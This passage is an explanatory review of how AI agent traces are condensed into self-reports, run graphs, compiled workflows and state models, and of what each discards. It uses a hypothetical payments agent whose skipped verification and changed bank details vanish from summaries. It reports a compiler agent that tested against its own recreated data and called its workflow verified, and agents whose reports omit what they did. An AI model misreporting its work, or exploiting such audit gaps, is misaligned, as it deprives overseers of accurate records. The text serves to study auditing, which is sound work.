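# How faithful are workflow summaries of what an AI agent did?

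## Traces, summaries and what it means for a summary to be faithful

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) with access to software tools, so it can act as well as write. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, distinguish the model, which is a fixed set of network weights, from the agent, which is that model plus tools and an environment in which it can use them. The agent works in a loop. The model reads the user's request and either answers or makes a tool call, for instance to open a file, run a command or send a payment. The surrounding software executes the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The loop repeats until the model produces a final message instead of another call.

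The same software usually keeps a record of all this, called the trace. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, includes in the trace the instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, reads and writes of stored memory, messages between agents, and the final response. What a trace actually contains depends on the product. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) examined the default logs of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both record the user's messages, the text the agent showed the user, and every tool call with its arguments and result, all with time stamps. They also record the model's reasoning, but encrypted. But *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) points out that deployed logs and released benchmark data often keep a call's arguments and drop its result.

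Few people read traces from end to end. Most read a shorter account written by the agent, another program or a colleague. Most research on whether that account can stand in for the trace dates from 2026 and concerns coding agents and simulated office tasks.

### Why reviewers rarely read the whole trace

A typical trace is short enough for a patient reviewer to read. Across 4,265 coding sessions from 43 developers, Zhu and colleagues found a median of 25 tool calls, but the mean was 101, and the longest 1% of sessions had about 1,438 or more. Research agents produce much longer traces. In the example Pilditch and colleagues use, an agent told to produce a machine-learning paper from a brief generated almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), 89% of them in work it delegated to sub-agents. Reviewing such a run takes subject experts who can connect events far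 apart in the transcript, and the time they have does not increase with the length of the run.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and only 41 reported logging or auditing the agent's actions. About 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up even with the code. The respondents were volunteers, not a representative sample, but one in five is low given that about half of them work with confidential code or sensitive data. Reading the code carefully is no substitute for auditing the actions, because an agent can run a command that deletes data, or expose a password by reading a file, without any sign of it in the code it delivers.

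Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found much the same in interviews with 17 experienced developers in mid-2025. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning of their own accord. When reviewing finished work, several treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, which assumes the agent followed the plan.

Some condensing therefore looks unavoidable. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that a listing detailed enough to expose errors is too wordy to review, while an overview of the process can hide the errors that the agent made in carrying it out. A full record can also be hard to use because a reviewer usually starts from a conclusion and wants to know what supports it. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) observe in *LEDGER* that a chronological record can be complete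 and still not show which of its events bear on that conclusion.

### Four kinds of summary

People use "summary" for things that differ a good deal in origin and purpose. The most familiar is the self-report, the closing message in which the agent tells the user what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares it with two other records of the same session: the plan the agent stated beforehand and the log of its tool calls. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the software records the log as the calls happen, so the log can serve as a check on the other two.

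When the text of a long session nears the model's input limit, the software replaces the earlier history with a summary. This is called compaction, and it happened at least once in 9.7% of the sessions in *TraceLab*. At the end of such a session, the agent may be reporting on work that it can see only in condensed form.

A program separate from the agent makes a run graph by taking the trace of one finished run and drawing it as steps joined by arrows. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one such program, Trace2Flow, and calls its graphs "descriptive rather than prescriptive", meaning that they explain how the agent performed a task that is already over. *AgentTrails* (2026) describes a related kind of graph that shows which step produced the data a later step used. Raw traces rarely contain this information explicitly, so drawing a graph involves judgement. In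 Kim and colleagues' system, LEDGER, ordinary code extracts the individual records, and a language model then decides which of them belong together and which arrows connect them. Kim and colleagues describe the resulting structure as an interpretation and the records as independent of it.

A compiled workflow can look exactly like a run graph, but it is built to do the task next time. TraceCompiler turns many runs of one recurring task into a program that needs the model only for the choices that remain open. The motive is usually cost or speed. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) cites a system, PreAct, that compiles a successful run on a graphical interface and replays it 8.5 to 13 times faster. Developers of such tools are right to discard retries, dead ends and lookups whose results were never used. For one task, requesting money through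 the payment app Venmo, El Yadouni and Li reduced 34 observed calls to 11. But someone who wants to know what happened in the original runs might care most about the removed calls.

State models also pool many runs, in order to describe them as a group. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, reduce every message and tool call to a short activity name such as "search" or "edit", then map which activity followed which across a collection of runs, including failed ones. The maps for twelve public datasets had only 7 to 43 states. Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, builds a similar map by sorting millions of steps into clusters of similar ones and treating each run as a path through the clusters. Because a state model merges runs, it can contain paths that no recorded run took.

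Self-reports, run graphs and state models describe what an agent did, while compiled workflows prescribe what it should do. A description can easily become prescriptive, however. Users of Trace2Flow can edit a graph of a past run and execute it again, and Cho and colleagues use their state models to flag runs in progress that look likely to fail, which turns a description of past behaviour into something like a norm. In an audit, the risk is that a reader mistakes a cleaned-up procedure for an account of what the agent did.

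### A payments agent

Suppose a company has an agent that pays its suppliers. The agent has four tools. *Lookup* reads a supplier's record, *verify* checks the bank details on that record against an outside source, *change details* edits the record, and *pay* sends money to the account number that the latest lookup returned. The agent completes 1,000 runs.

In 998 of the runs, the order is lookup, verify, lookup, pay. In run 412 it is lookup, pay, so the agent pays without any check. In run 873 it is lookup, verify, change details, lookup, pay. The agent verifies one set of bank details but then replaces them, so the payment goes to an unchecked account.

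A summariser with all 1,000 traces and one line to fill would very likely write:

> lookup → verify → lookup → pay

An auditor learns from this line that the process includes a verification step before payment. The line doesn't show how many runs it summarizes, whether all of them followed the process, or whether the account that passed verification was the account that received the money. An auditor looking for fraud would want to see runs 412 and 873 before the other 998, but can't tell from the line that those two runs exist.

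### Omissions and unsupported claims

A faithful summary should include nearly everything its reader needs and few claims that the trace doesn't support. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since a copy of the trace omits nothing and a blank page contains no unsupported claims.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measure the two separately. For a log $L$ of tool calls and a report $R$, they define omission as the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

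$$\mathrm{Om}(L,R) = 1 - \frac{|\{a \in L : \text{some claim in } R \text{ matches } a\}|}{|L|}$$

To find unsupported claims, we work in the other direction, starting with each claim in the report and checking whether anything in the log supports it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw a small example while watching people use a web-browsing agent. The on-screen text listed three items as added to a food order, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

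The same two requirements apply to workflows that cover many runs. Their names, fitness and precision, come from process mining, the older field that reconstructs business processes from event logs. El Yadouni and Li require a compiled workflow to explain the successful traces (fitness) and to permit no unsupported behaviour (precision). Because fitness covers only successful traces, a workflow can meet this standard even if it cannot represent the runs that went wrong.

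If the payments line is read as a claim about each of the 1,000 runs, it contains both omissions and unsupported steps, though very few of either. The traces contain 3,999 tool calls, and the line covers all but one of them (0.025%), the change of details in run 873. Of the 4,000 steps the line implies, two (0.05%) never happened, the verification and the second lookup in run 412. The summary is almost perfect by either measure, but it is useless for deciding whether every payment went to a verified account.

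Counting actions is not enough to measure faithfulness, because a count gives a routine lookup the same weight as a change of bank details. Faithfulness depends on what the reader wants to find out. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) account for this in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* by putting the same questions to a reader who has only the agent's reports and to one who has the full record, then comparing the answers. In one case, an agent wrote two test scripts for a database tool, each with its own purpose, and its report mentioned a test with a fake version of the tool. That was enough for a manager who wanted to know whether the agent had tested anything, but not for a reader who wanted to know which scripts it had created and what each one did. Xu and colleagues classify such cases as "mentioned but insufficient", separately from plain omissions.

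Readers form their questions partly from the summary, so if it omits something, they may not know to ask about it. In another of the cases, an agent working on the web framework Django noticed that under certain custom set-ups, a password change could later cause a server error instead of logging the user out. Its progress reports did not convey this, and a supervisor who had only the reports would have had no reason to ask. This is why the first demand is about what the reader *needs*, which can be more than the reader thinks to request. Whoever writes the summary therefore has to decide in advance which questions it must be able to answer. For the payments agent, one of them is surely whether any run paid an account that had not passed verification.

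### What the agent did and why it did it

A trace is good evidence of what an agent did, at least for the calls and results it contains, but it is less reliable evidence of why the agent did it. Wang and colleagues sort the links in a record by whether the software logged them, someone inferred them afterwards, or the agent declared them. A model's written reasoning belongs in the last group because it is text the model produced, not an observation of the computation behind its action. A model can cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored memory it never mentions.

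The reasoning in a trace is often incomplete. Anthropic's documentation states that its interface returns a summary of Claude's reasoning, "never the raw chain of thought", and that many models return none by default. OpenAI's reasoning models also expose only summaries, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI systems while they run. Of the 5,851 coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 670 contained any recorded thinking, with a median length of 40 characters. A workflow that gives a reason for each step may therefore be a summary of a summary. El Yadouni and Li treat such text as auxiliary evidence and never as ground truth.

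Suppose the trace of run 873 also contains an e-mail from the supplier announcing a new bank account, and the agent read it just before the change. The order of events does not establish that the e-mail caused the change, although that is the obvious explanation and may well be right. To test it, someone would have to rerun the agent from the same point without the e-mail, probably several times, and see whether it still edits the record. Until then, an auditor can write that the agent changed the bank details after verifying the old ones and before paying, and can list the e-mail among the things it had read.

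## How a trace is turned into a workflow, and what each stage discards

A program that turns traces into a workflow works in stages, and each stage discards some of its input. Some of that loss is intended. Whether the rest matters depends on what the workflow is for, which differs across three systems from August and September 2026. Trace2Flow's run graphs are for checking, TraceCompiler's workflows are for reuse, and the state models of Cho and colleagues are for describing many runs as a group.

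### Trace2Flow: one run becomes a graph

Trace2Flow starts from a trace and a library of node specifications. Each specification describes one operation that a workflow can contain, such as listing the files in a folder, and gives its inputs and outputs. In the first stage, which Wu and colleagues call grounding, the program selects the tool calls relevant to the task and matches them to specifications. This produces a catalogue of the operations the agent performed, with an example output from the trace for each. The catalogue omits calls that looked irrelevant and, presumably, actions that fit no specification.

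A language model then reads the user's original prompt, the trace and the catalogue, and writes a compact draft of the graph. It determines which operations the process needed, how to configure them and which data passes between them. For example, if a later step has `list_1.files` as its input, it uses the file list from step `list_1`. Most of the judgement happens at this stage. A failed first attempt contributed nothing to the result, so the model may well leave it out as an operation the process didn't need. The prompt might also pull the draft towards what the user asked for and away from what the agent did. This did not happen in at least one of Wu and colleagues' test cases, where the task was to add only new customer reviews to a spreadsheet. The agent added all of them, and the graph correctly showed no filtering against the old reviews.

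In the last stage, ordinary code compiles the draft into nodes and arrows and runs two checks. Every step the draft refers to must exist, and every output must be of a kind the next step accepts. If a check fails, the model gets the error and one more attempt. These checks establish that the graph is well formed, but neither compares it with the run.

In run 873, the payments agent changed the supplier's bank details after verifying the old ones. A draft with the steps lookup → verify → lookup → pay would omit that change but still pass both checks, since all of its steps exist and the data types fit. In run 412, the agent never called *verify*, so the catalogue contains no such operation and the model should not be able to draw one. Grounding therefore protects against invented steps, but neither it nor the later checks protect against omitted ones.

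Wu and colleagues validated Trace2Flow's translation on the same tasks they had used to refine it, so it is unknown how often the system omits a step on unfamiliar runs. They present it as a tool for studying users, not as a general method of translating traces.

### TraceCompiler: many runs become one procedure

TraceCompiler processes many runs together and starts by discarding some of them entirely. It groups conversations by how similar the requests and the actions that followed are, then sets aside any group that is too small. In a test on 720 simulated travel conversations, with a minimum group size of five, only 357 ended up in a usable group. El Yadouni and Li warn that this grouping does not reproduce from the data they released, so the exact share means little. Still, under this rule, a task the agent carried out only once or twice gets no workflow.

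Logs often contain several names for the same operation, so the compiler next maps every call to a common vocabulary of app and action, such as `venmo.auth` for logging in to Venmo. It marks an unfamiliar tool as "unmapped" instead of giving it the nearest familiar name. This stage discards any difference between calls that now share a name.

The compiler then labels each call as essential, recovery, exploratory, redundant, policy-required, unknown or "dead output". A call is dead output if no later argument, decision or answer used its result. The compiler removes calls only on positive evidence, so unknown calls stay. El Yadouni and Li consider the most serious mistake to be confusing repetition that is noise with repetition that is part of the task. Counting calls cannot separate the two, so the compiler compares their arguments. If the arguments shift a little from call to call until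 one succeeds, the calls are retries and the compiler keeps only the last. If they differ systematically, as in one search per song, each call is a separate step. If only a page number advances, the calls form a loop.

In the payments agent's trace, *pay* takes its account number from the latest lookup, and no step takes its input from *verify*, which returns only yes or no. The agent may well have continued because of that result, but no argument in the trace proves it. The compiler could therefore classify *verify* as dead output and delete the step an auditor most wants to see, unless it counts the agent's decision to continue as a use of the result. The label "policy-required" presumably exists for such steps, but it helps only if the compiler has access to the policy.

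Finally, the compiler builds typed nodes for tool calls, data transformations, decisions, and points where a model or a person must choose. It draws an arrow only where a later call uses a value that must have come from an earlier one. It also classifies every argument by origin, as a constant, a value the user supplied, a copy or transformation of an earlier result, or a value a model must work out at run time. This stage discards most of the specific values from the original runs, because they will be different next time.

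The Venmo example, in which 34 calls became 11, comes from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps for testing agents. About half of the original calls looked up documentation. In one run the agent retried a login with a corrected credential, and the compiler reduced the two attempts to a single login. The compiler left one choice to a model, whether to look for the recipient among Venmo friends or phone contacts. The tables El Yadouni and Li released for these runs list only 30 of the 34 calls, as they acknowledge, so readers cannot yet use them to check what happened to every call.

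A language model carries out the analysis by following written instructions, so two compilations of the same traces may differ. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* tested this with a similar compiler by compiling three AppWorld tasks three times each. The graphs for one task, following artists on Spotify, had 20, 15 and 19 nodes, although the traces were identical. Each of the nine workflows solved all ten of its test cases, so the differences are harmless for reuse. But a reader who took the nodes as a record of what the agent had done would get three different accounts from the same evidence. In an earlier compilation in the same project, the compiler agent recreated the artist data it had seen in the traces, ran its workflow against this copy and reported the workflow as verified. Counting solved cases would not reveal this mistake.

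### The playlist that TraceCompiler would not touch

The second task that El Yadouni and Li compiled was to update a Spotify playlist with the songs on a to-do list in the app Todoist. Three runs of the task took 106 calls. The compiler removed 36 documentation lookups, six reads with unused results, and five retries or requests for further pages of results, leaving 59 calls. Its rule for repetition worked well here. It kept up to seven song searches per run because each had a different query, and it dropped a request for the list of Todoist projects, which the agent had made twice with identical arguments without using the answer.

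The compiler could determine that the agent had done something to a playlist, but not whether it had added or removed songs. AppWorld has separate tools called `show_playlist`, `add_song_to_playlist` and `remove_song_from_playlist`, but the exported traces used a single name for all three and no longer contained the playlist or song identifiers. The rest of the trace did not resolve the ambiguity, because the agent had read the documentation for both operations in all three runs.

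El Yadouni and Li list the merged names and the missing direction as two separate limits, but the first very probably explains the second, since a call name like `remove_song_from_playlist` includes the direction. Anyone with the original logs could presumably have seen the direction immediately.

TraceCompiler has a rule for this situation. If the traces leave an irreversible effect undetermined, and above all if the candidates are opposites, the compiler produces no executable workflow. It may not leave the choice to a model at run time either, because that model would have less evidence than the compiler had. So it reported the ambiguity and stopped. (A user could in fact undo a change to a playlist by hand, but the same rule would apply to a bank transfer.)

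This safeguard works only when the workflow has to run. A program must call one tool or the other, so the missing information blocks it. A diagram for human readers can omit that information. A box labelled "update playlist" looks complete, and readers have no reason to suspect that the label covers two opposite actions, so a descriptive summary can suffer the same loss as TraceCompiler did without anyone noticing. El Yadouni and Li recommend renaming conservatively, which seems right, and an auditor could also ask for the list of original names behind each label. El Yadouni and Li compiled only two of AppWorld's 56 recurring scenarios, so it is unknown how often the compiler would decline to produce a workflow.

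### How much denoising removes

Two tasks might be unusually easy to condense, so El Yadouni and Li also measured removable calls across all 56 scenarios, which contained 14,128 calls. They counted only documentation lookups and calls that exactly repeated an earlier call in the same run. These made up 51.4% of calls in the median scenario. The share ranged from 12.1% to 99.3%, with the middle half of scenarios between 41.9% and 74.1%. In a few scenarios the agent repeated one read hundreds of times, so they report the median rather than the share across all calls combined.

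The count is too low because it misses retries with slightly different arguments, page-by-page loops, and unused reads that were not exact repeats. It is also too high because it includes every exact repeat, even if the agent had changed something between the two calls and was checking the result. El Yadouni and Li add that they did not run the shortened workflows for all these scenarios, so not every call counted as removable has been shown to be saved. All the traces came from one agent of a common type that alternates written reasoning with actions. An agent that read less documentation or repeated itself less would have a lower figure.

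With those reservations, about half of what this agent did in a typical scenario would leave no mark in a workflow built for reuse.

### Why an auditor may want the noise back

The payments agent shows how merging exact repeats can go wrong. In the 998 ordinary runs, the agent looks up the supplier twice with the same argument and nothing changes in between, so the reader loses very little if the two lookups are merged. In run 873, the agent edited the bank details between two identical lookups, and the second returned a different account number. A rule that compares only the calls can't distinguish these cases. The compiler would also have to compare the results or detect the edit.

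Dropping failed attempts causes a similar problem. A workflow meant for reuse needs only the login that worked, but an auditor might ask which credential the agent tried first, where it found the second and whether it had permission to use it. A compiler can also reasonably drop a read of a password file if the agent never used the contents, though an auditor would probably want to know about it.

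Repetition can also be a sign of how a run went. Cho and colleagues counted how often agents looped back to an earlier state. Among traces from SWE-agent, a coding agent, failed runs contained 54.8 such loops on average and successful runs 25.3. In WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, the pattern reversed, with 6.4 loops in failed runs and 9.9 in successful ones. Cho and colleagues suggest that looping there reflects useful exploration. A high count may therefore indicate either trouble or useful exploration, and a reader has to see what the agent was repeating to tell which.

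Denoising is still useful, because without it a reviewer would have to read the whole trace, including every repeated read. But TraceCompiler has to classify each call before it can remove any, so it could keep the removed calls in a separate list with the reason for each removal. An auditor could then skip the documentation lookups and go straight to the failed attempts.

### The state model: all runs on one map

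Cho and colleagues abstract further from the individual run. They first reduce the collection of traces to activity names, and a message that contains a tool call is usually named after the tool. For SWE-agent, they sorted 175 different commands into seven categories. This first step discards arguments and results, so a map of the payments agent would contain the action "pay" without the amount or account.

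The program next arranges the sequences of names in a prefix tree, which branches wherever two runs diverge. This stage loses very little, since each distinct opening sequence has its own state and the tree records how many runs passed through it. The payments agent's 1,000 runs would produce a tree with nine states, including the start. Run 412 would be easy to find, as the only run on a branch that goes from the first lookup straight to payment.

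But trees of real traces are enormous. The 2,000 SWE-agent traces followed 1,730 different paths, and an older algorithm that leaves most of the tree intact needed 59,510 states for them. Cho and colleagues therefore merge all states that the agent reached by the same action. If $\kappa(q)$ is the last action on the way to state $q$, the rule is

$$q \sim q' \iff \kappa(q) = \kappa(q')$$

and the number of states falls to the number of distinct activity names plus one for the start. For SWE-agent that makes 25. The payments agent's nine states become five, connected as follows:

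| From | To | Times observed |
|---|---|---|
| start | lookup | 1,000 |
| lookup | verify | 999 |
| verify | lookup | 998 |
| lookup | pay | 1,000 |
| verify | change details | 1 |
| change details | lookup | 1 |

The map no longer shows run 412 separately. The arrow from lookup to pay stands for 1,000 payments, and it looks the same whether or not a verification came earlier in the run. A careful reader could still notice that there were only 999 verifications for 1,000 runs. But if the agent had verified twice in some other run, the total would have been 1,000 and nothing would have looked wrong. The map preserves which action directly followed which, but auditors often ask about something that should have happened several steps earlier.

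The last stage drops every transition that occurred exactly once, unless it is the only way out of its state. In this example, that deletes the arrow from "verify" to "change details".

### Learning only from runs that succeeded

Some methods discard all failed runs before deriving a workflow. This practice goes back at least to *Agent Workflow Memory*, a 2024 paper by Zora Zhiruo Wang and colleagues. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* reports that the earlier system derived routines from successful web-browsing runs and supplied them to the agent as text. The later paper's compiler also used only successful runs. This makes sense for an agent that has to repeat a task, because it shouldn't learn a procedure that failed.

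The compiler can still get the procedure wrong when it has too few successful traces. Two tasks in that study were to move an alarm earlier or later by a given amount and switch off the rest, and to delete songs released before or after a given year. From a single successful trace of each task, the compiler produced workflows that solved four of ten new alarm cases and two of ten new song cases. The traces contained only one kind of alarm, one direction and one comparison of years, and the compiler built all of these into the procedures, because a single run doesn't show which details are specific to the request. With three traces, both workflows solved all ten cases.

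How much of an agent's behaviour appears only in its failures seems to vary. When Cho and colleagues built a separate model from the successful SWE-agent runs, it contained 9 of the 25 states. The 16 missing states were rare variants in how the software had parsed tool output, not new kinds of decision. About 84% of the runs had failed, so failures had far more chances to contribute something rare. On tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the successful and failed runs gave models with the same structure but different frequencies. A workflow made from those successes alone would show the right steps, but not which of them tended to go wrong.

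Which runs the filter keeps also depends on who defines success, and how. If the test for the payments agent is whether the supplier's record shows a payment, runs 412 and 873 both pass, and a filter for successes keeps both. If the verification fails in another run and the agent correctly stops without paying, that run fails the same test and the filter removes it. The finished workflow would then contain a verification step with no branch for a negative result, and a reader could not tell from it whether the agent had ever acted on such a result.

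## How rare decisions disappear

A decision that an agent makes in one run out of a thousand can be missing from a workflow for four reasons. The collection of traces may not include that run. A filter may have removed the decision as noise, or the program may have merged it with more common behaviour. Or the trace may record what the agent did but not the circumstances that led to it. Collecting more runs would fix only some of these problems, so it helps to know which one occurred.

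### Decisions that no sampled run contains

Summarisers often work from a sample because having a language model read every trace is expensive. El Yadouni and Li give this expense as one reason, though not the main one, for compiling only two of AppWorld's 56 recurring tasks.

Suppose the payments agent skips verification in one run per 1,000 over the long term, and a reviewer collects 200 runs to summarise. The probability that all 200 include the verification is

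$$0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$$

so about four times out of five the reviewer cannot find the problem, however good the summariser is. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one unverified payment, the reviewer needs about 3,000 runs. The same arithmetic limits what a clean sample proves. If all 200 runs include the verification, the agent could still be skipping it in up to 1.5% of runs, at the usual 95% confidence.

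Sampling from a finished archive is hardly better. A reviewer who draws 200 of the agent's 1,000 runs has an 80% chance of missing run 412, the unverified payment, and a 64% chance of missing both that run and run 873, in which the agent changed the bank details after verifying them.

A state model has to capture many steps at once, some of them rare. Cho and colleagues prove a bound on how many traces this takes. Let $r$ be the number of transitions, meaning arrows from one activity to the next, and suppose that each appears in a run with probability at least $p_{\min}$. A given transition is then missing from all $N$ runs with probability at most $(1-p_{\min})^N$, which is no more than $e^{-Np_{\min}}$. The probability that at least one of the $r$ transitions is missing is at most $r$ times that. To keep it below a chosen risk $\delta$, one needs

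$$N \ge \frac{1}{p_{\min}} \ln\frac{r}{\delta}$$

For the coding agent SWE-agent, which has 51 transitions and a $p_{\min}$ of about 0.01, the bound requires about 693 traces at a risk of 0.05, well within the 2,000 available. This requirement barely grows with the number of transitions, but it grows in proportion to the rarity of the rarest one. If the rarest transition appeared in one run per 1,000, the bound would require about 6,900 traces. A transition that rare would have about a 14% chance of being absent from all 2,000.

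The bound assumes that runs are independent draws from one distribution, which is only approximately true. Cho and colleagues found that dependence between traces raises the number needed by about 11% on average, which would make it roughly 770 for SWE-agent. Choosing $p_{\min}$ seems to me a bigger problem, because nobody can measure the frequency of a step that has never appeared. The 693 traces are enough for steps that occur in at least 1% of runs, but rarer steps may still be missed.

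Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) applies one of their methods, the Chao1 estimator, to event logs, with distinct behaviours in place of species. If $S$ behaviours have appeared so far, $f_1$ of them exactly once and $f_2$ exactly twice, the usual form of the estimate for the total is

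$$\hat{S} = S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

The idea is that if many behaviours have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared yet. But according to the paper, a small sample may happen to contain no behaviour that occurred exactly once, which makes it wrongly look complete. For example, a sample of 200 ordinary payments contains one order of steps, repeated 200 times, so the estimate is that no other order exists.

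### When a missing variation becomes a rule

When a workflow is meant to be reused, a missing variation can make it fail as well as leave it incomplete. The alarm and song workflows described earlier failed most of their test cases when compiled from one trace, but none when compiled from three. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) reports that both still passed 10 of 10 cases when compiled from five, ten or all available traces. A third task, following artists on Spotify, needed only one trace.

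The compiler had seen only one direction and built only that one into the alarm procedure, which implied, without evidence, that the task never goes the other way. It also based the way it read requests on the wording of its single trace, so a paraphrase could break the procedure. Most of each failed procedure was still correct. Across the ten cases, the one-trace workflows passed 59 of 80 checks for alarms and 54 of 80 for songs, so a reviewer who skimmed the results might well have thought the workflows were nearly right.

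The experiment can't show that three traces are enough. García-Carrasco and colleagues generated 76 cases from only 20 instructions, 8 for artists and 6 each for alarms and songs. They put one case of every instruction among the traced runs before setting any aside for testing. A test case therefore had a new user, new data and new dates, but its instruction always matched one in the full set of traces.

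Three traces can't cover all six alarm instructions, so the compiler probably did generalise to some that were not in its traces. But the six differ only in which alarm to move, in which direction and by how much. No test case contains a different kind of request, such as moving the alarm to seven o'clock or leaving the weekend alarms on. García-Carrasco and colleagues say that a task with a kind of variation absent from the first three traces would keep failing with ten traces, and that their curve would not show it.

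They also point out that ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. That precision is enough for their purpose, which was to compare a workflow with the agent it replaces at roughly equal success. But ten successes provide almost no evidence about how the workflow handles a case that arises once in a thousand requests.

### Decisions that a filter removes

In run 873, a decision reaches the summariser and still disappears. The filter that Cho and colleagues use deletes the arrow from "verify" to "change details" because the agent took that step only once. The arrow from "change details" back to "lookup" also occurred once, but the filter keeps it because it is the only arrow out of that state. The finished map contains a box for changing bank details with an arrow leading out but none leading in, so a reader who follows the arrows from the start never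 reaches it.

An isolated box might at least prompt an attentive reader to ask how the agent got there. But the box is isolated only because the agent never changed bank details at any other point. If it had also changed them at the start of some runs, for suppliers who had asked for an update, the summary would show an ordinary route to the box and omit only the dangerous one.

The filter also weakens the guarantee about sample size. In the proof of the 693-trace bound, a transition counts as found once it appears in one trace, but the filter runs afterwards and usually removes transitions that appear only once. For a step that happens once per 1,000 runs, a 95% chance of seeing it at least twice requires about 4,700 runs instead of 3,000. The Chao1 estimator depends on behaviours seen exactly once, so a reader who has only the filtered map can no longer use the estimator to work out roughly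 how much is missing.

A threshold of one occurrence is mild compared with common practice in process mining. *Discovering Block-Structured Process Models From Event Logs Containing Infrequent Behaviour*, by Leemans, Fahland and van der Aalst, uses a relative threshold. Their program drops an arrow if its count is less than a fraction $k$ of the count of the most frequent arrow out of the same state, but only where the unfiltered log yields no clear structure. Suppose $k$ is 0.1 and the payments agent had changed the details after verification in 90 of the 999 runs with a verification. The other 909 would continue normally, and since 90 is less than a tenth of 909, the filter would remove all 90.

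Collecting more runs does not help here. In 10,000 runs, a decision made once per 1,000 runs would occur about ten times and easily pass Cho and colleagues' filter, but it would be just as rare relative to the common path.

### The case for filtering, and what it costs

Filtering is useful because unfiltered models are often unreadable. Conforti, La Rosa and Ter Hofstede (2017), in *Filtering Out Infrequent Behavior from Business Process Event Logs*, treat rarely travelled paths as outliers that can harm the analysis of a process. Leemans and colleagues note that leaving out rare behaviour makes a model simpler but unable to reproduce part of the log. They argue that this trade-off is usually favourable, because a model a fifth of the full size can typically explain 80% of the observed behaviour. Such a model suits someone who wants to know how a process normally works.

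*Discovering More Precise Process Models from Event Logs* (2017) describes the usual statistical assumption behind such filters, that a few occurrences of an activity are too little evidence to establish how it relates to other activities. This is true of general patterns, since one change of bank details after verification does not show that the agent tends to do this, or under what conditions. But an auditor may only need to know whether it ever happened, and one occurrence is enough to establish that.

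The same paper argues that frequency filters can remove the wrong activities even when the goal is a readable model. An activity that occurs at arbitrary points in a process clutters the model whether it is rare or frequent, and a filter that removes rare activities keeps the frequent ones. Documentation lookups by AppWorld's agent might be an example, since they made up about half of its calls in the Venmo task and had no effect on the result.

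Some rare behaviour follows firm rules, and a filter that removes it hides a regular part of the process. *Data-driven Process Discovery* (Mannhardt, de Leoni and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that finds such cases. For each pair of activities, the program trains a decision tree, which is a sequence of simple tests on the recorded data, to predict whether the second activity will directly follow the first. If the tree predicts well on cases it was not trained on, the program keeps the arrow between them, even if it is rare. Random errors should mostly fail this test, because nothing in the data predicts them.

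Mannhardt and colleagues tried the program on a hospital's billing records, which covered 100,000 cases. It found six connections that a frequency filter with the same settings had removed, the rarest of which had occurred 212 times. One led straight to the end of the process and depended on a special code for cases with nothing to bill. The researchers discussed all six with an employee who worked in the process and found that several belonged to recognised exceptions such as intensive care.

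In a second log, of about 150,000 Italian traffic fines, the program recovered a path that had occurred 83 times, in which the case ended after the driver heard the result of an appeal. Most of these cases ended correctly, because the authority had dismissed the fine. But others, with high postal expenses, ended while the fine was still due, which should not happen. A filter that hid the path would have hidden both the legitimate exceptions and the apparent errors.

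This approach could help with agents, but it needs repeated cases, since a decision tree can be trained and tested on eighty-three cases but not on one. It also considers only pairs of neighbouring steps, as Mannhardt and colleagues acknowledge, so it could not connect a payment with a verification that should have come two steps earlier. *Discovering Infrequent Behavioral Patterns* presents an algorithm, WoMine-i, that searches for rare behaviour directly. It takes a process model and extracts the structures that are uncommon in the log. The model presumably has to be unfiltered, since the algorithm can't extract a path that filtering has removed.

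### Decisions that blend into ordinary ones

The filter keeps both of run 412's transitions, from the start to "lookup" and from "lookup" to "pay", because each occurred 1,000 times. The run was unusual because it combined these two common steps, but the merged map doesn't record that combination.

Deleting run 412 from the archive and rebuilding the map would leave every box and arrow the same and lower only two counts, each from 1,000 to 999. In both versions, a reader can trace a path from the start through "lookup" to "pay" without passing "verify". That path describes a real payment only if run 412 is in the archive. Otherwise, it is a side effect of merging. An auditor who noticed the path could not tell from the map whether it described a real payment, and so could raise a false alarm or dismiss a real violation.

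Cho and colleagues note that a trace can pass as normal if it preserves the familiar pairs of neighbouring steps. They measured one form of this limitation by removing one step from real sequences and checking whether their models still accepted the result. The models rejected between 61% and 98% of the shortened sequences, depending on the dataset. The lowest rate was for a simulated telecom helpdesk, where 39% passed. Not all of these passes are mistakes, since an agent that searches four times could reasonably have searched three times. Still, missing steps, which would include skipped checks, were the hardest to detect of the kinds of change they tested.

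To keep run 412 visible, a developer would have to both lengthen the memory and switch off the filter. If each state stood for the last two activities, a lookup at the start of a run would be a different state from a lookup after a verification, and run 412 would have its own arrow. But the filter would delete that arrow, because it would occur only once, in a state with another way out. Without the filter, the map would also show every other rare transition.

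Developers may have little reason to do this. When Cho and colleagues based some of their failure-prediction signals on the last two activities, the predictions became slightly worse on average. The qualities that make a state model good at predicting failures can be quite different from those that make it useful to an auditor.

### Decisions recorded without their circumstances

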